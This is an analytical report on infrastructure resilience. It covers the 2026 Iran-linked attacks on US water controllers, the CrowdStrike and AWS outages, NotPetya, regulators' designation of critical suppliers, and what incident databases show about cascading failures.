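The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. On 7 April the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and four other federal bodies published the advisory *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Programmable logic controllers are small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. Hackers affiliated with Iran had been disrupting these controllers in the local government, water and energy sectors since at least March, and a few victims had lost money or had their operations interrupted. Lyngaas also reports in *Iran-linked hackers have disrupted multiple US industrial sites* that the victims included oil and gas sites. The agencies updated the advisory on 22 July, four days before the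 first reports from Minnesota.

Minnesota's technology agency announced that a coordinated attack had disrupted utilities in more than 30 communities, according to StateScoop. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) explains that the agency counted every system where investigators had confirmed malicious activity, including those that never lost service, so there were fewer outages than intrusions.

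On 30 July, the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reported incidents in at least seven states. Some utilities had lost pressure or had flooding. CISA (2026) reported that the attacks had also led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. Michigan Public's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026) reported that nine systems in Michigan were affected and all kept operating safely. By 11 August the count had reached 12 states, according to Paganini's *Iran-Linked Hackers Target More US Water Infrastructure in New Jersey and Alabama* (2026).

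The largest official figure is CISA's count of more than 100 internet-exposed systems that hackers targeted in July, whether or not anything stopped working. The headline of SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) calls these systems "utilities", but one utility may own several. NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *FBI Warns Hackers Target U.S. Water Supply Systems* (2026), a November report of an FBI warning, repeats the July facts and describes no new wave of attacks.

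US intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks but had not reached a firm conclusion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026). President Trump blamed Minnesota's government instead. In late November the security company Palo Alto Networks published research that strengthens the case against Iran. The research tied an Iran-linked group to attacks on American water utilities and British energy targets, according to ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026).

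### What the August advisory reports about AI

In August the National Security Agency and four other agencies published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (AA26-231A, 2026). The agencies warn that hackers were using AI to write scripts for attacking Siemens S7 controllers. They describe this as reconnaissance and capability development, probably in preparation for later disruption. They list cascading failures among the possible consequences but report no outage and name no country.

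None of the official accounts attributes the Minnesota disruption to AI. An analyst at WaterISAC, which shares threat information among water utilities, told the Washington Post that the attackers used "low sophisticated tactics". *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the AI-generated scripts target a device that played a key role in the water attacks. That is true of programmable logic controllers in general, but at the end of July the FBI had seen those attacks only on controllers from a different manufacturer than the one the August advisory covers.

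The advisory still matters for defenders. Experts told Sabin that attackers once had to obtain a device or work through its manuals before they could target it, and that AI reduces the time and skill this takes. Suppose a region's utilities use four makes of controller, and a specialist needs three months to learn each one. Preparing to attack all four would take a year. If AI cut the work to a week for each make, it would take a month. Buying different equipment for different sites, which would have helped in Poland, still limits the damage from any single flaw, but it delays attackers much less than it used to.

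The July attackers also avoided the hardest part of the coordination problem that GovAI identified. They could reach the controllers directly from the internet, so they did not need to hide inside dozens of networks for weeks. To do serious harm, though, they would have had to keep the equipment out of action after the stored water ran out.

### How long people went without water

The best-documented outage in Minnesota was in a town of about 1,700 people. On the morning of 27 July, its well and treatment plant stopped, and the town asked residents to save water while it drew on its water tower. Workers took manual control of a pump and restored the flow in a couple of hours, according to *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026). In a city of about 80,000, the attack cut the water system's communications, but crews kept the system running with no harm to water levels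 or quality.

One of the more serious cases was at a utility in Georgia. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Metro Atlanta water system hit by cyberattack possibly linked to Iran* (2026) reports that the utility serves more than 250,000 people. A pump station failed at about 1 a.m. on 27 July, and some customers had low pressure or no water until about 4 a.m. WABE's *Expert says Georgia water system attack highlights critical security deficiencies* reports that the utility later announced that unauthorised cyber activity "may have caused or contributed to" the failure. Even if all 250,000 people had lost water for three hours, the loss would total about 31,000 person-days, half that of the 2015 power cut in Ukraine.

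Ordinary faults do similar damage. Ten days earlier, the Atlanta Department of Watershed Management (2026) issued a boil-water notice affecting 47,800 customers because of a power cut at a pump station. In 2025, three Minneapolis suburbs that share a water system had to boil their water after a computer problem, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *'Perfect storm' led to Twin Cities suburban boil water advisory* (2025).

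The longest recovery followed a March ransomware attack on a North Dakota treatment plant that serves 80,000 people. RedState's *Iran-Linked Hackers Are Targeting America's Water Systems* (2026), an article on a conservative news site, reports that nobody has publicly identified the attackers.

| Case | Cause | Effect on customers | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota plant, March 2026 | Ransomware | No effect on water quality | 16 hours of manual operation, over two weeks to rebuild |
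| Minnesota town, July 2026 | Cyberattack | Request to save water | A couple of hours |
| Georgia utility, July 2026 | Possibly a cyberattack | Low or no pressure for some | Pressure back in three hours, boil-water notice lifted the next day |
| Atlanta area, July 2026 | Power cut | Boil-water notice | Notice lifted the next day |
| Three Minnesota suburbs, 2025 | Computer problem | Boil-water notice | Notice lifted the next day |

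All three boil-water notices lasted about a day. When pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, so utilities test the water before they tell people it is safe. Repairing a pump in one hour instead of three would therefore do little to shorten the notice.

### Separate pipes, shared weaknesses

Minnesota has more than 1,000 water systems for about five million residents, but fewer than 100 electric utilities, according to a security expert quoted by Construction Dive. The attack affected 30 water systems, or about 3% of the state's total. Even if all 30 had stopped completely, the others would have carried no extra load, because water does not reroute across a state as electricity does. Models that rank nodes by their connections or load are therefore of little use here, except within a single utility's pipes.

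Because water systems are separate, they also cannot cover for one another when one fails. In Georgia, customers noticed the loss of one pump station within hours. Sabin cites a report in The Telegraph that Iran-backed hackers broke into a British power plant at around the time of the American attacks, and that the plant shut down for four days. That was about 30 times as long as the Georgia outage, but it had no effect on Britain's wider electricity supply. The newspaper did not say what type of plant it was, but the N-1 rule covers the loss of any single station.

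Water systems with separate pipes can still use the same contractor. The FBI and EPA noticed that several victims had similar network set-ups supplied by third parties, which may let an attacker repeat one success at many sites. Water towers and treatment plants in different towns could then fail from a common cause, as the Polish wind farms did. A breach at a small Kansas maker of water-utility technology shows another possible route into water systems, although the company was apparently not part of the July campaign, according to The Algemeiner's *Hack of Water Sector Supplier Draws FBI Scrutiny* (2026).

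The most useful list for defensive spending would therefore rank contractors and equipment by how many people depend on them. Ranking water plants by size would put the plant in a town of 1,700 people near the bottom, even if its contractor had set up plants in 50 other towns the same way.

### What water needs, and what needs water

Water systems need electricity most urgently. The three Minnesota suburbs came within an hour of running out of water in 2013, after a storm cut power to the pumps and a large water main burst. How long a town can manage without its pumps depends on how much water it has stored and how fast people use it. If a tower holds enough water for 12 hours of normal use, it lasts 18 hours when residents cut their use by a third. The Minnesota town's request was therefore sensible, even though its plant restarted so soon.

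Losing communications matters less if the equipment keeps working without them. The FBI and EPA found that the harm depended on whether a controller only monitored equipment or also ran it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation. Korkali and colleagues' grid simulations suggested a similar conclusion.

Treatment also needs chemicals, but plants keep a stock, so a missed delivery takes longer to affect treatment than a power cut. A fault in the controllers that dose the chemicals is a more immediate concern because it can affect the water at once. The July update to the April advisory warned that intruders had left some industrial systems able to become unsafe without alerting anyone. Utilities that test their water independently of the control system would be more likely to notice such a failure.

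Other services depend on water over different periods:

- Firefighters lose their hydrants as soon as the pressure goes, unless they can bring water by tanker or pump it from a lake or river.
- Hospitals can be affected within hours, as when several in Portugal had to stop dialysis during the 2025 blackout.
- Data centres and power stations that cool their equipment with mains water can continue until their own stored water runs out. Many power stations take water directly from rivers or the sea and would not be affected.

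The 2026 attacks provide little evidence about these later effects, because the documented interruptions lasted only hours. None of the federal notices reports that a hospital, fire service or power station failed for lack of water. A power cut lasting days would be a better test. The closest example is Texas in 2021, where more than 14 million people had to boil their water.

An attack on water controls during a long power cut would be much worse than either alone. Staff can run a pump by hand only if it has electricity, so manual operation, the main defence in July 2026, would fail at every site without a working generator. Utilities should practise manual operation on backup power, with normal communications switched off.

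### Cheap defences and who pays for them

The most important defences are simple. CISA tells utilities to take controllers off the public internet, replace default passwords and restrict who can connect remotely. It warns that contractors may have installed modems the utility does not know about. The FBI and EPA add that utilities should practise manual operation and test their backups.

Small utilities have few staff to run their plants manually. McLaughlin interviewed one of the two operators who run water and wastewater in a Vermont town. If a plant needed someone present at all times, two operators would each have to work 84 hours a week. They could probably keep that up for a few days, but not for a month.

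In 2023 the EPA tried to require cybersecurity audits of water utilities, but it withdrew the policy after Missouri, Arkansas, Iowa and some industry groups sued. Jones (2026) reports in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* that support for minimum standards and more funding has grown since the attacks. The mayor of the Minnesota town objects that states order upgrades without paying for them. McLaughlin also reports that the Trump administration has cut the federal cybersecurity workforce, which small utilities rely on for help.

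Rob Lee, head of the security company Dragos, told McLaughlin that leaders would have to ask people to pay a little more, perhaps 15 cents on a water bill. Suppose households pay that monthly and average 2.5 people.

| Who collects the money | People served | Raised per year |
|---|---|---|
| The Minnesota town | 1,700 | About $1,200 |
| The Georgia utility | 250,000 | $180,000 |
| All of Minnesota | 5 million | $3.6 million |

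The town could not hire anyone with $1,200, but the statewide total could pay for a team that helps every small utility, so a state fund seems better than leaving each utility to spend its own 15 cents. Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky likewise call for hands-on help for smaller systems, with federal support, in *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026).

The EPA offers water utilities free cybersecurity assessments, and a DARPA-funded project aims to train AI agents to defend water controls in real time. The Water Watch Center, which opened in August to support small utilities, had signed up utilities in 26 states by late November, and more than 100 systems had contacted it, according to *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026).

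The United States has about 50,000 water systems that serve homes year-round. At roughly 400 a year, the centre would need 125 years to hear from all of them. Its founders' plan to work through the companies that already provide security services to utilities is far more promising. If each company served 40 utilities, the centre would need to reach only 1,250 companies, which would take about three years at the same pace. Regulators could speed this up by making contractors responsible for the security of the equipment they install, so that a town with two operators does not have to check the work itself.

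## Shared software and cloud services: CrowdStrike in 2024 and Amazon in 2025

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. On 20 October 2025 a fault in one database service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage, disrupted tens of thousands of organisations. Both were accidents. The CrowdStrike crashes all had the same cause, as did the attacks on similar controllers in American water plants, while the AWS failure was a cascade inside a single company.

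### A faulty update that was live for 78 minutes

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of intrusion. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the machine. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon new detection rules over the Internet.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule that required 21 inputs when the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. The program that checked rules before release was also designed for 21, so it approved them. Four earlier releases had worked because their rules accepted any value for the last input, so the software never read it. A rule sent out on 19 July needed that value, which caused the software to read past the end of its list and crash Windows.

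CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computers that were offline during those 78 minutes were not affected, nor were Mac and Linux machines. CrowdStrike already released full versions of its software in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but neither protection applied to detection rules. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected machines first and waited to see what happened, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

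Withdrawing the file did not fix machines that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. By 29 July, ten days later, about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was almost complete.

The crash affected less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) explains that the effects were still broad because many organisations that run critical services use CrowdStrike. Insurance Journal reported that the crash grounded flights, took broadcasters off air and cut customers off from healthcare and banking.

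The insurance company Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the Fortune 500 (the largest American companies by revenue), excluding Microsoft. The figures below come from its report *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024).

| Sector | Companies affected | Direct loss |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | About three quarters | $1,938 million |
| Banking | About three quarters | $1,149 million |
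| Airlines | All six | About $860 million |
| Manufacturing | About 6 of 130 | $36 million |
| All sectors | About a quarter | $5,400 million |

The worldwide cost must have been higher, since the estimate covers only 500 companies and leaves out their customers' knock-on losses. Parametrix expected insurers to pay only 10% to 20% of the Fortune 500 losses, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. The risk-modelling company CyberCube estimated losses of $400 million to $1.5 billion for the whole cyber insurance market, according to CIO Dive.

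### A cascade inside one company

The AWS outage began in one of the company's largest groups of data centres, in northern Virginia. Customers and many of AWS's own services store information there in a database called DynamoDB. A program that needs to reach the database first looks up its address in the domain name system (DNS), the Internet's directory.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the address disappeared. Several copies of an automated program kept the directory entry up to date. One copy was running unusually late and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list because it was out of date, which left the entry empty from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October. The program could not repair it.

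Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but other services kept failing until 2:20 p.m. The original fault lasted less than a fifth of the 14.5 hours that AWS counts as the outage.

| Service | Disrupted (Pacific time) | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB database | 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. | Its address was missing |
| Starting new virtual machines | 11:48 p.m. to 1:50 p.m. | The system that manages the servers needed DynamoDB, and later had too large a backlog |
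| Load balancers, which spread traffic across machines | 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m. | Automatic checks tested new machines before their network connections were ready, then removed working capacity |
| Lambda, which runs short programs | 11:51 p.m. to 2:15 p.m. | It needed DynamoDB at first, and later lost machines to the failed checks and could not replace them |
| Some Redshift data-analysis systems | 11:47 p.m. to 4:05 a.m. on 21 October | They were waiting for replacement machines |

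The backlog best explains why the outage lasted so long. The system that manages AWS's servers has to renew an agreement with each server every few minutes. These agreements lapsed while DynamoDB was unreachable, and the system then tried to renew them all at once. Suppose it can process 1,000 renewals a minute and each request expires after five minutes. It can clear a queue of 3,000 in time. But in a queue of 100,000, all but the first 5,000 requests expire before their turn and rejoin the queue, so the system is fully occupied and makes almost no progress.

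AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers limited incoming requests and restarted some of the managing computers to clear their queues. Limiting requests worked for the same reason that load shedding works on a power grid. The overload models described earlier therefore fit failures inside a cloud provider fairly well, although the excess load was a backlog of work instead of rerouted power.

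AWS's customer support site switched to another region as planned, but it still locked out legitimate customers. Its designers had prepared for a supporting system that stopped responding, but that system returned incorrect responses instead. An attacker who falsifies data could defeat this kind of backup more easily than one who cuts a connection.

Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy. Once DynamoDB returned, customers with enough of them could often work normally, but those that start extra machines for the morning rush could not. Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* reports disruption at about 30% of the more than 7,000 software and cloud providers it monitors. Payment apps, a ride-hailing company, games, video services and restaurant ordering systems had trouble.

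Parametrix estimated that American companies lost $500 million to $650 million. CyberCube estimated that the outage affected nearly 70,000 organisations and would cost insurers $38 million to $581 million, probably towards the lower end. This is plausible because most cyber policies pay nothing for the first 8 to 12 hours. Zywave (2025) cites a Moody's analysis of more than 570 service providers, in which 59% of AWS's clients were working again within eight hours and 79% within twelve.

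By Parametrix's estimates, CrowdStrike's update cost 500 large companies eight to eleven times as much as the AWS outage cost all American companies. AWS could repair its fault centrally, while CrowdStrike's customers had to repair their own computers. The worst part of the AWS outage also came at night in the United States.

AWS had some warning that its services depended on DynamoDB. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a DynamoDB failure in September 2015 that also disrupted other services in the region. Microsoft had a similar problem nine days after the 2025 outage, when a mistaken configuration change caused widespread failures in one of its cloud services, according to Actuarial Review.

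### Ten sites that share one component

A map of cables and power lines would show no link between an airline in Atlanta and a hospital in Manchester. Both can still stop in the same minute if they run the same software. Such a map would show the AWS data centres, but all of them had power and network connections throughout the outage. (An Internet exchange that loses its electricity is a different problem, and maps are useful for it.)

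Shared software raises the risk that many sites fail together, as the shared gas compressor does in the Texas example. If ten sites each have an independent 1% chance of failing on a given day, the chance that all ten fail together is 10<sup>−20</sup>. If all ten need one component that has a 1% chance of failing that day, the chance that they all fail together is at least 1%. An analyst could not tell these two cases apart from records of ordinary faults at single sites.

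Most real systems lie between these extremes. Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model, in which a share β of each site's failure risk comes from a cause common to all *n* sites. If each site fails with probability *p*, the chance that all fail together is approximately

$$P_{\text{all}}=\beta p+\big((1-\beta)p\big)^n$$

| Share of risk with a common cause | Chance that all ten sites fail |
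|---|---|
| 0% | 10<sup>−20</sup> |
| 1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 1% |

If even one failure in a hundred has a common cause, the chance of losing all ten sites rises by a factor of 10<sup>16</sup>. Adding an eleventh site with the same software barely reduces that chance.

Splitting ten sites evenly between two suppliers cuts the chance of losing all ten from 1% to 0.01%. But it raises the chance of losing at least five from 1% to about 2%, because a failure at either supplier now takes down five. A second supplier is therefore worth the cost only if five sites can do the essential work. Buyers should also check that the suppliers do not both run on the same cloud.

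### NotPetya and attacks through suppliers

In June 2017 Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with NotPetya, software that made computers unusable. The first failures had a common cause, an infected update to a Ukrainian accounting program that the victims all used. The failures then cascaded as NotPetya spread by itself from computer to computer, and multinational companies with offices in Ukraine soon lost machines on other continents.

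The White House said in February 2018 that the attack had caused billions of dollars of damage across Europe, Asia and the Americas. Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in *Wired* cites a White House estimate of $10 billion in total damage. He lists losses of $870 million at the drug maker Merck, $400 million at the delivery company FedEx and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk.

Greenberg also reports that Maersk had about 150 copies of the servers that control access to its network. NotPetya destroyed all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected. The copies would have protected Maersk against independent faults, but they shared a network, so a single attack could destroy every copy that was online.

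An attack through a supplier would avoid much of the coordination problem that GovAI identified. In the earlier example of an attack on 60 sites, a 1% risk of discovery at each site left a 55% chance that the attack would stay secret. An attacker who uses one supplier has to stay hidden in only one place, and the damage can begin everywhere at once. The supplier route is therefore safer for the attacker unless the supplier has at least a 45% chance of noticing. A large security company might well have a better chance than that, but a small maker of accounting software probably would not.

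AI could help an attacker find a flaw in a supplier's defences, but it could also help the supplier find that flaw first. Defenders may have the advantage, because one well-funded supplier can protect thousands of customers that could not protect themselves. AI would be less help to attackers in controlling how far an attack spreads. NotPetya spread well beyond Ukraine, and a government that launched a similar attack might damage its own country's companies or provoke a response it did not want.

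### Why electricity kept flowing

Neither accident caused a known blackout, and neither did NotPetya, although Greenberg counts six power companies among its Ukrainian victims, along with more than 22 banks, two airports and at least four hospitals in Kyiv.

The most likely explanation is that the other services need fresh information for every transaction. A bank has to approve each card payment within seconds. An airline has to match passengers, crew and aircraft for every flight, and a nurse needs to know which drugs a patient has already had. Hospitals can return to paper, but then they treat fewer people. Generators and power lines, by contrast, can keep working for hours without new instructions, as the Polish wind farms did when their controllers failed.

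Utilities also usually separate their grid-control computers from their office computers, and many protective devices do not run Windows. Parametrix's loss estimates fit this explanation. They include no separate figure for utilities, but manufacturers, which also rely on operational technology, had very small losses relative to their revenue.

This protection has limits. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel along the east coast of the United States, shut down for several days after ransomware hit its business computers, although the attack did not reach the pipeline's controls. A power company needs its office systems to schedule crews and order parts, so a long outage of those systems would be much harder to manage than a short one. Utilities that move control functions to a cloud service should make sure each power station and substation can run safely without it.

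### How regulators choose critical suppliers

Financial regulators have gone furthest in identifying suppliers whose failure could disrupt many organisations. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. The EU's three financial supervisors collect the registers, assess each supplier and hear its objections before deciding whether to designate it as critical, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

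The assessment has two steps, which Springlex (2024) reproduces from the regulation. A supplier normally has to meet every criterion in the first step before the supervisors examine it in more detail. Advisera's *CDR 2024-1502 Article 2* lists two of the first measures:

- the share of financial firms, in each category, that use the supplier for critical or important functions
- the share of total assets that those firms hold.

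The supervisors also consider how easily customers could replace the supplier. Their first list, ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025), has 19 names. It includes AWS, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Bloomberg, two data-centre companies and several telephone companies, but not CrowdStrike.

Britain has a similar regime, in which the Treasury chooses the suppliers. HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024) says the Bank of England warned in 2021 that reliance on a few cloud providers could threaten financial stability. Parliament passed the necessary law in 2023, but oversight of the first four suppliers (AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle) began only on 13 July 2026. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 in November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Five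 of the nine companies are also on the EU list, and CrowdStrike is on neither list.

British regulators can demand information from suppliers, test their resilience and enforce rules, but only for services that matter to the whole financial system, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers. In the EU, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control supervisors will have over American cloud providers, because the list names only the European subsidiaries of some of them.

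A survey by British regulators found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of the systems that UK financial firms consider most important (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). EU supervisors expect AI companies to come under direct DORA oversight (Seyfferth, 2026, *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen*). If many banks use the same AI model to detect fraud, a fault in that model could affect all of them at once.

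### Can concentration measures rank suppliers?

The EU's measures work as a first screen, much like the points system for American substations. They identified AWS, which was also on the British list. Their omission of CrowdStrike is more worrying, because its 2024 update cost Fortune 500 banks over $1 billion. The supervisors may have had good reasons to leave it out, such as a smaller share of the European market or the availability of other security software. But customers cannot switch security software during an outage, so being able to replace it over a year would do little to protect them.

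Counting customers also leaves out how long each one would be unable to work. Suppose 1,000 sites use a cloud service, and a fault stops 30% of them for three hours. The loss is 900 site-hours. Another 200 sites use a security program, and a bad update stops 75% of them for 48 hours. That loss is 7,200 site-hours, eight times as much, although the program has a fifth as many customers. If its maker releases updates in stages and catches the fault after reaching 5% of the sites, the loss falls to 360 site-hours, and the cloud service becomes the greater risk.

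The right order also differs between sectors. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) notes that healthcare companies suffered heavily from the CrowdStrike update but are less exposed to outages at the big cloud providers. The EU and British regimes count only financial firms, so a supplier that could stop most hospitals or airlines might appear on neither list.

Direct contracts also show only some of a company's dependencies. A bank may buy three services from three companies that all run on AWS, and none of its contracts would mention the program that keeps DynamoDB's address up to date. Only AWS can map such dependencies, and regulators should use their new powers to request that map.

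To decide where to spend on defence, a government could rank suppliers across all critical sectors by how much service their failure would interrupt, measured in site-hours or person-days. It would need to know how many organisations use each supplier, directly or indirectly, how long they can work without it and how long repairs would take. Hospitals and airlines could estimate how long they can work without a supplier by practising for a day without each of their main systems.

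## Incident records: how often failures cross from one sector to another

Investigators studied the blackouts in Italy, Texas and Spain thoroughly because they were unusual, so these cases cannot show how often a failure in one sector disables another. Measuring that requires a record of ordinary incidents. A Dutch team found one in a database of serious infrastructure failures around the world, updated daily from news reports.

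### Cascades that are wide but short

*Empirical Findings on Critical Infrastructure Dependencies in Europe* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2009) examined patterns in European failures when the database held more than 2,375 incidents. *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2010) analysed the database again with a cut-off date of June 2009, when it held more than 4,500. Both analyses found that fewer sectors start cascades than many models assume. News reports hardly ever described effects between sectors that depend on each other.

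*The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures* (van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011) reports that cascades are not rare, but that they follow a small number of one-way paths around energy and telecommunications, and most end quickly. *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* (Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues, 2016) summarises media-based failure statistics in much the same way. Most cascades start in energy or in information and communications technology and reach several other sectors, but services four or five steps down a chain rarely fail.

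Cascades can be common but short if the first service to fail has far more dependents than the ones after it. In an invented example, a power failure affects 20 services, each with a 30% chance of stopping, so 6 stop on average. If each service that stops has two dependents, each with a 10% chance of stopping, the expected number of further failures is 1.2 at the second step, 0.24 at the third and 0.05 at the fourth. In such a case, backup power for the first 20 services can do more good than a detailed study of the fourth step.

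A 2004 flood in Rome followed this pattern. A broken water pipe flooded a telecommunications centre, and Stergiopoulos and colleagues list six direct effects. The airport closed its check-in and baggage services, banks and post offices had delays, a news agency had trouble sending data, and many landline and mobile calls failed. The city's power distributor lost remote monitoring and control of its network, but the list does not include a power cut. Inside the centre, the water stopped the backup generators from starting and damaged the batteries, so three sources of power failed from a common cause.

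A database could record the Rome flood as one cascade or as seven failures, one for each organisation or service affected. Under the second method, six of the seven failures, or 86%, resulted from another failure. An analyst must also decide whether the power distributor "failed" when its customers still had electricity. Percentages from different databases are therefore hard to compare unless their compilers made the same choices.

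### What newspapers leave out

Journalists are more likely to report a failure that stops trains and closes banks than one that affects a single company. Suppose 1,000 failures occur, 50 of which cross into another sector. If newspapers cover 80% of those 50 but only 10% of the rest, a database built from their reports would contain 40 cascades and 95 other failures. Cascades would make up about 30% of the database but only 5% of real failures. This bias could partly explain why van Eeten and colleagues found that cascades are not rare.

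Other biases work in the opposite direction. A rail company may blame a "technical problem" without saying that its telephone supplier had failed. Managers at the smaller Polish heat and power plant did not know that an attack had stopped their turbine, so a journalist was unlikely to have known either.

Backup supplies also hide dependencies. If a mobile-phone mast has a four-hour battery and 95% of local power cuts are shorter than that, at most one cut in twenty can shut the mast down. A count of past failures would therefore make its dependency on the grid look weak, even though a day-long blackout would shut it down.

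Van Eeten and colleagues found no wide array of unknown dependencies. Two members of the team, Klaver and Luiijf, later put more weight on hidden dependencies in *Analyzing the Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructures*, giving the example of electricity networks that need precise time signals. The two positions are compatible because news reports reveal a dependency only after it has caused visible trouble, so they would not show dependence on a time signal that has never failed for long.

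*What are cascading disasters?*, written ten years after the first Dutch analysis, says most future disasters will probably cascade "to a greater or lesser extent", which is broad enough to include nearly any power cut that stops a lift. The paper also puts wide-area power failures at about one a year worldwide. At that rate, ten years of perfect records would contain only about ten, too few to show which combinations of services fail in the worst cases. The Dutch data also end six years before hackers first cut power in Ukraine, so they contain no example of the kind of attack that most worries defence planners.

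The findings of Van Eeten and colleagues support concentrating on energy and telecommunications. Van Eeten and colleagues also conclude that the findings undermine the case for more intrusive government oversight, but the evidence for this is much weaker, because a rule may be worth its cost if it prevents one rare event, such as the Texas blackout of 2021.

### When one network slows another's repairs

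Stergiopoulos and colleagues describe an escalating failure, in which one disruption makes a separate disruption worse or longer. For example, a flooded road can keep a repair crew from reaching the site of a power cut. A count of cascades would not include this case, because the flooded road did not cause the power cut.

For *Recovery coupling in multilayer networks*, Danziger and Barabási (2022) copied the online outage maps of American electric utilities several times an hour during 2019 and recorded more than 5 million outages, with the location and repair time of each. At most utilities, repairs in a two-hour period rose in proportion to outages 95% of the time. After large disruptions, repairs fell below that proportion.

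One windstorm in the northern Midwest caused more than 55,000 outages and over 60 million lost customer-hours. Even if each customer were only one person, that would be about 40 times the disruption from the 2015 attack in Ukraine.

A shortage of crews could also explain slow repairs after a storm, so Danziger and Barabási looked at where the delays occurred. When Tropical Storm Imelda flooded the Houston area in September 2019, crews took more than 10 hours to repair 40% of outages within 5 kilometres of a flooded road, but fewer than 5% of those over 30 kilometres away. Repairs in the storm area had taken no longer than usual during the previous 60 days. Repairs far from the floods also took no longer than usual, although a general shortage of crews should have slowed repairs everywhere.

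The comparison is persuasive, but distance from a flooded road can reflect equipment damage as well as crew delays. Water that covers a road may also submerge the electrical equipment beside it, and that equipment could take longer to repair even if crews arrived on time. Records of when crews set out, arrived and finished would separate the two effects.

Danziger and Barabási's model makes the repair rate depend on the condition of a supporting network nearby:

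$$r=r_0\,[1-\alpha(1-y)]$$

where *r*<sub>0</sub> is the normal repair rate, *y* is the share of nearby supporting nodes that work, and α, between 0 and 1, is how strongly repairs depend on them. If α is 0.8 and half the supporting nodes have failed, repairs proceed at 60% of the normal rate, so a six-hour job takes ten hours.

Slower repairs also let damage accumulate. If nodes fail at a constant rate *d*, the share out of service settles at

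$$f=\frac{1}{1+r/d}$$

When the repair rate is nine times the damage rate, 10% of nodes are out of service at any time. If repair slows to 60% of that rate, the share rises to about 16%.

In the model, two networks that need each other for repairs can recover from small shocks but stay collapsed after a large one, even when the normal repair rate is high. For example, crews may be unable to restore power without telephones, which themselves need power. Texas might have had this problem in 2021 if its whole grid had gone down.

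Only full dependence, with α equal to 1, reproduced the shape of the slowdown in the outage data. Taken literally, this means repairs stop wherever the supporting network has failed. That is too pessimistic for a utility with boats, satellite phones and its own fuel, but the result is a good reason for utilities without them to buy them. The data cover only electricity, so they cannot show how much a power cut delays the repair of roads or telephones.

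Danziger and Barabási are more sceptical than the Dutch team about failures that spread directly between networks. They say that a decade of research has produced no convincing evidence of a cascade in the power grid setting off cascades in other infrastructure. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cascade. The Dutch database includes power cuts that stop trains, even if failures do not multiply inside the rail network or return to the grid. The recorded incidents contain many cases of one network's failure disrupting another, but very few in which failures then multiplied inside the second network or returned to the first.

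### Ranking places by their past outages

Outage records can also guide spending directly. *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (Ganbold, Webster and Roy, 2026) uses nearly 1.4 million outage records from 2,984 American counties between 2015 and 2023. It scores each outage by multiplying its duration by the largest number of customers affected, and calls a county a hotspot in any year when its total score is in the top 10%. A county's persistence index is the share of the nine years in which it was a hotspot.

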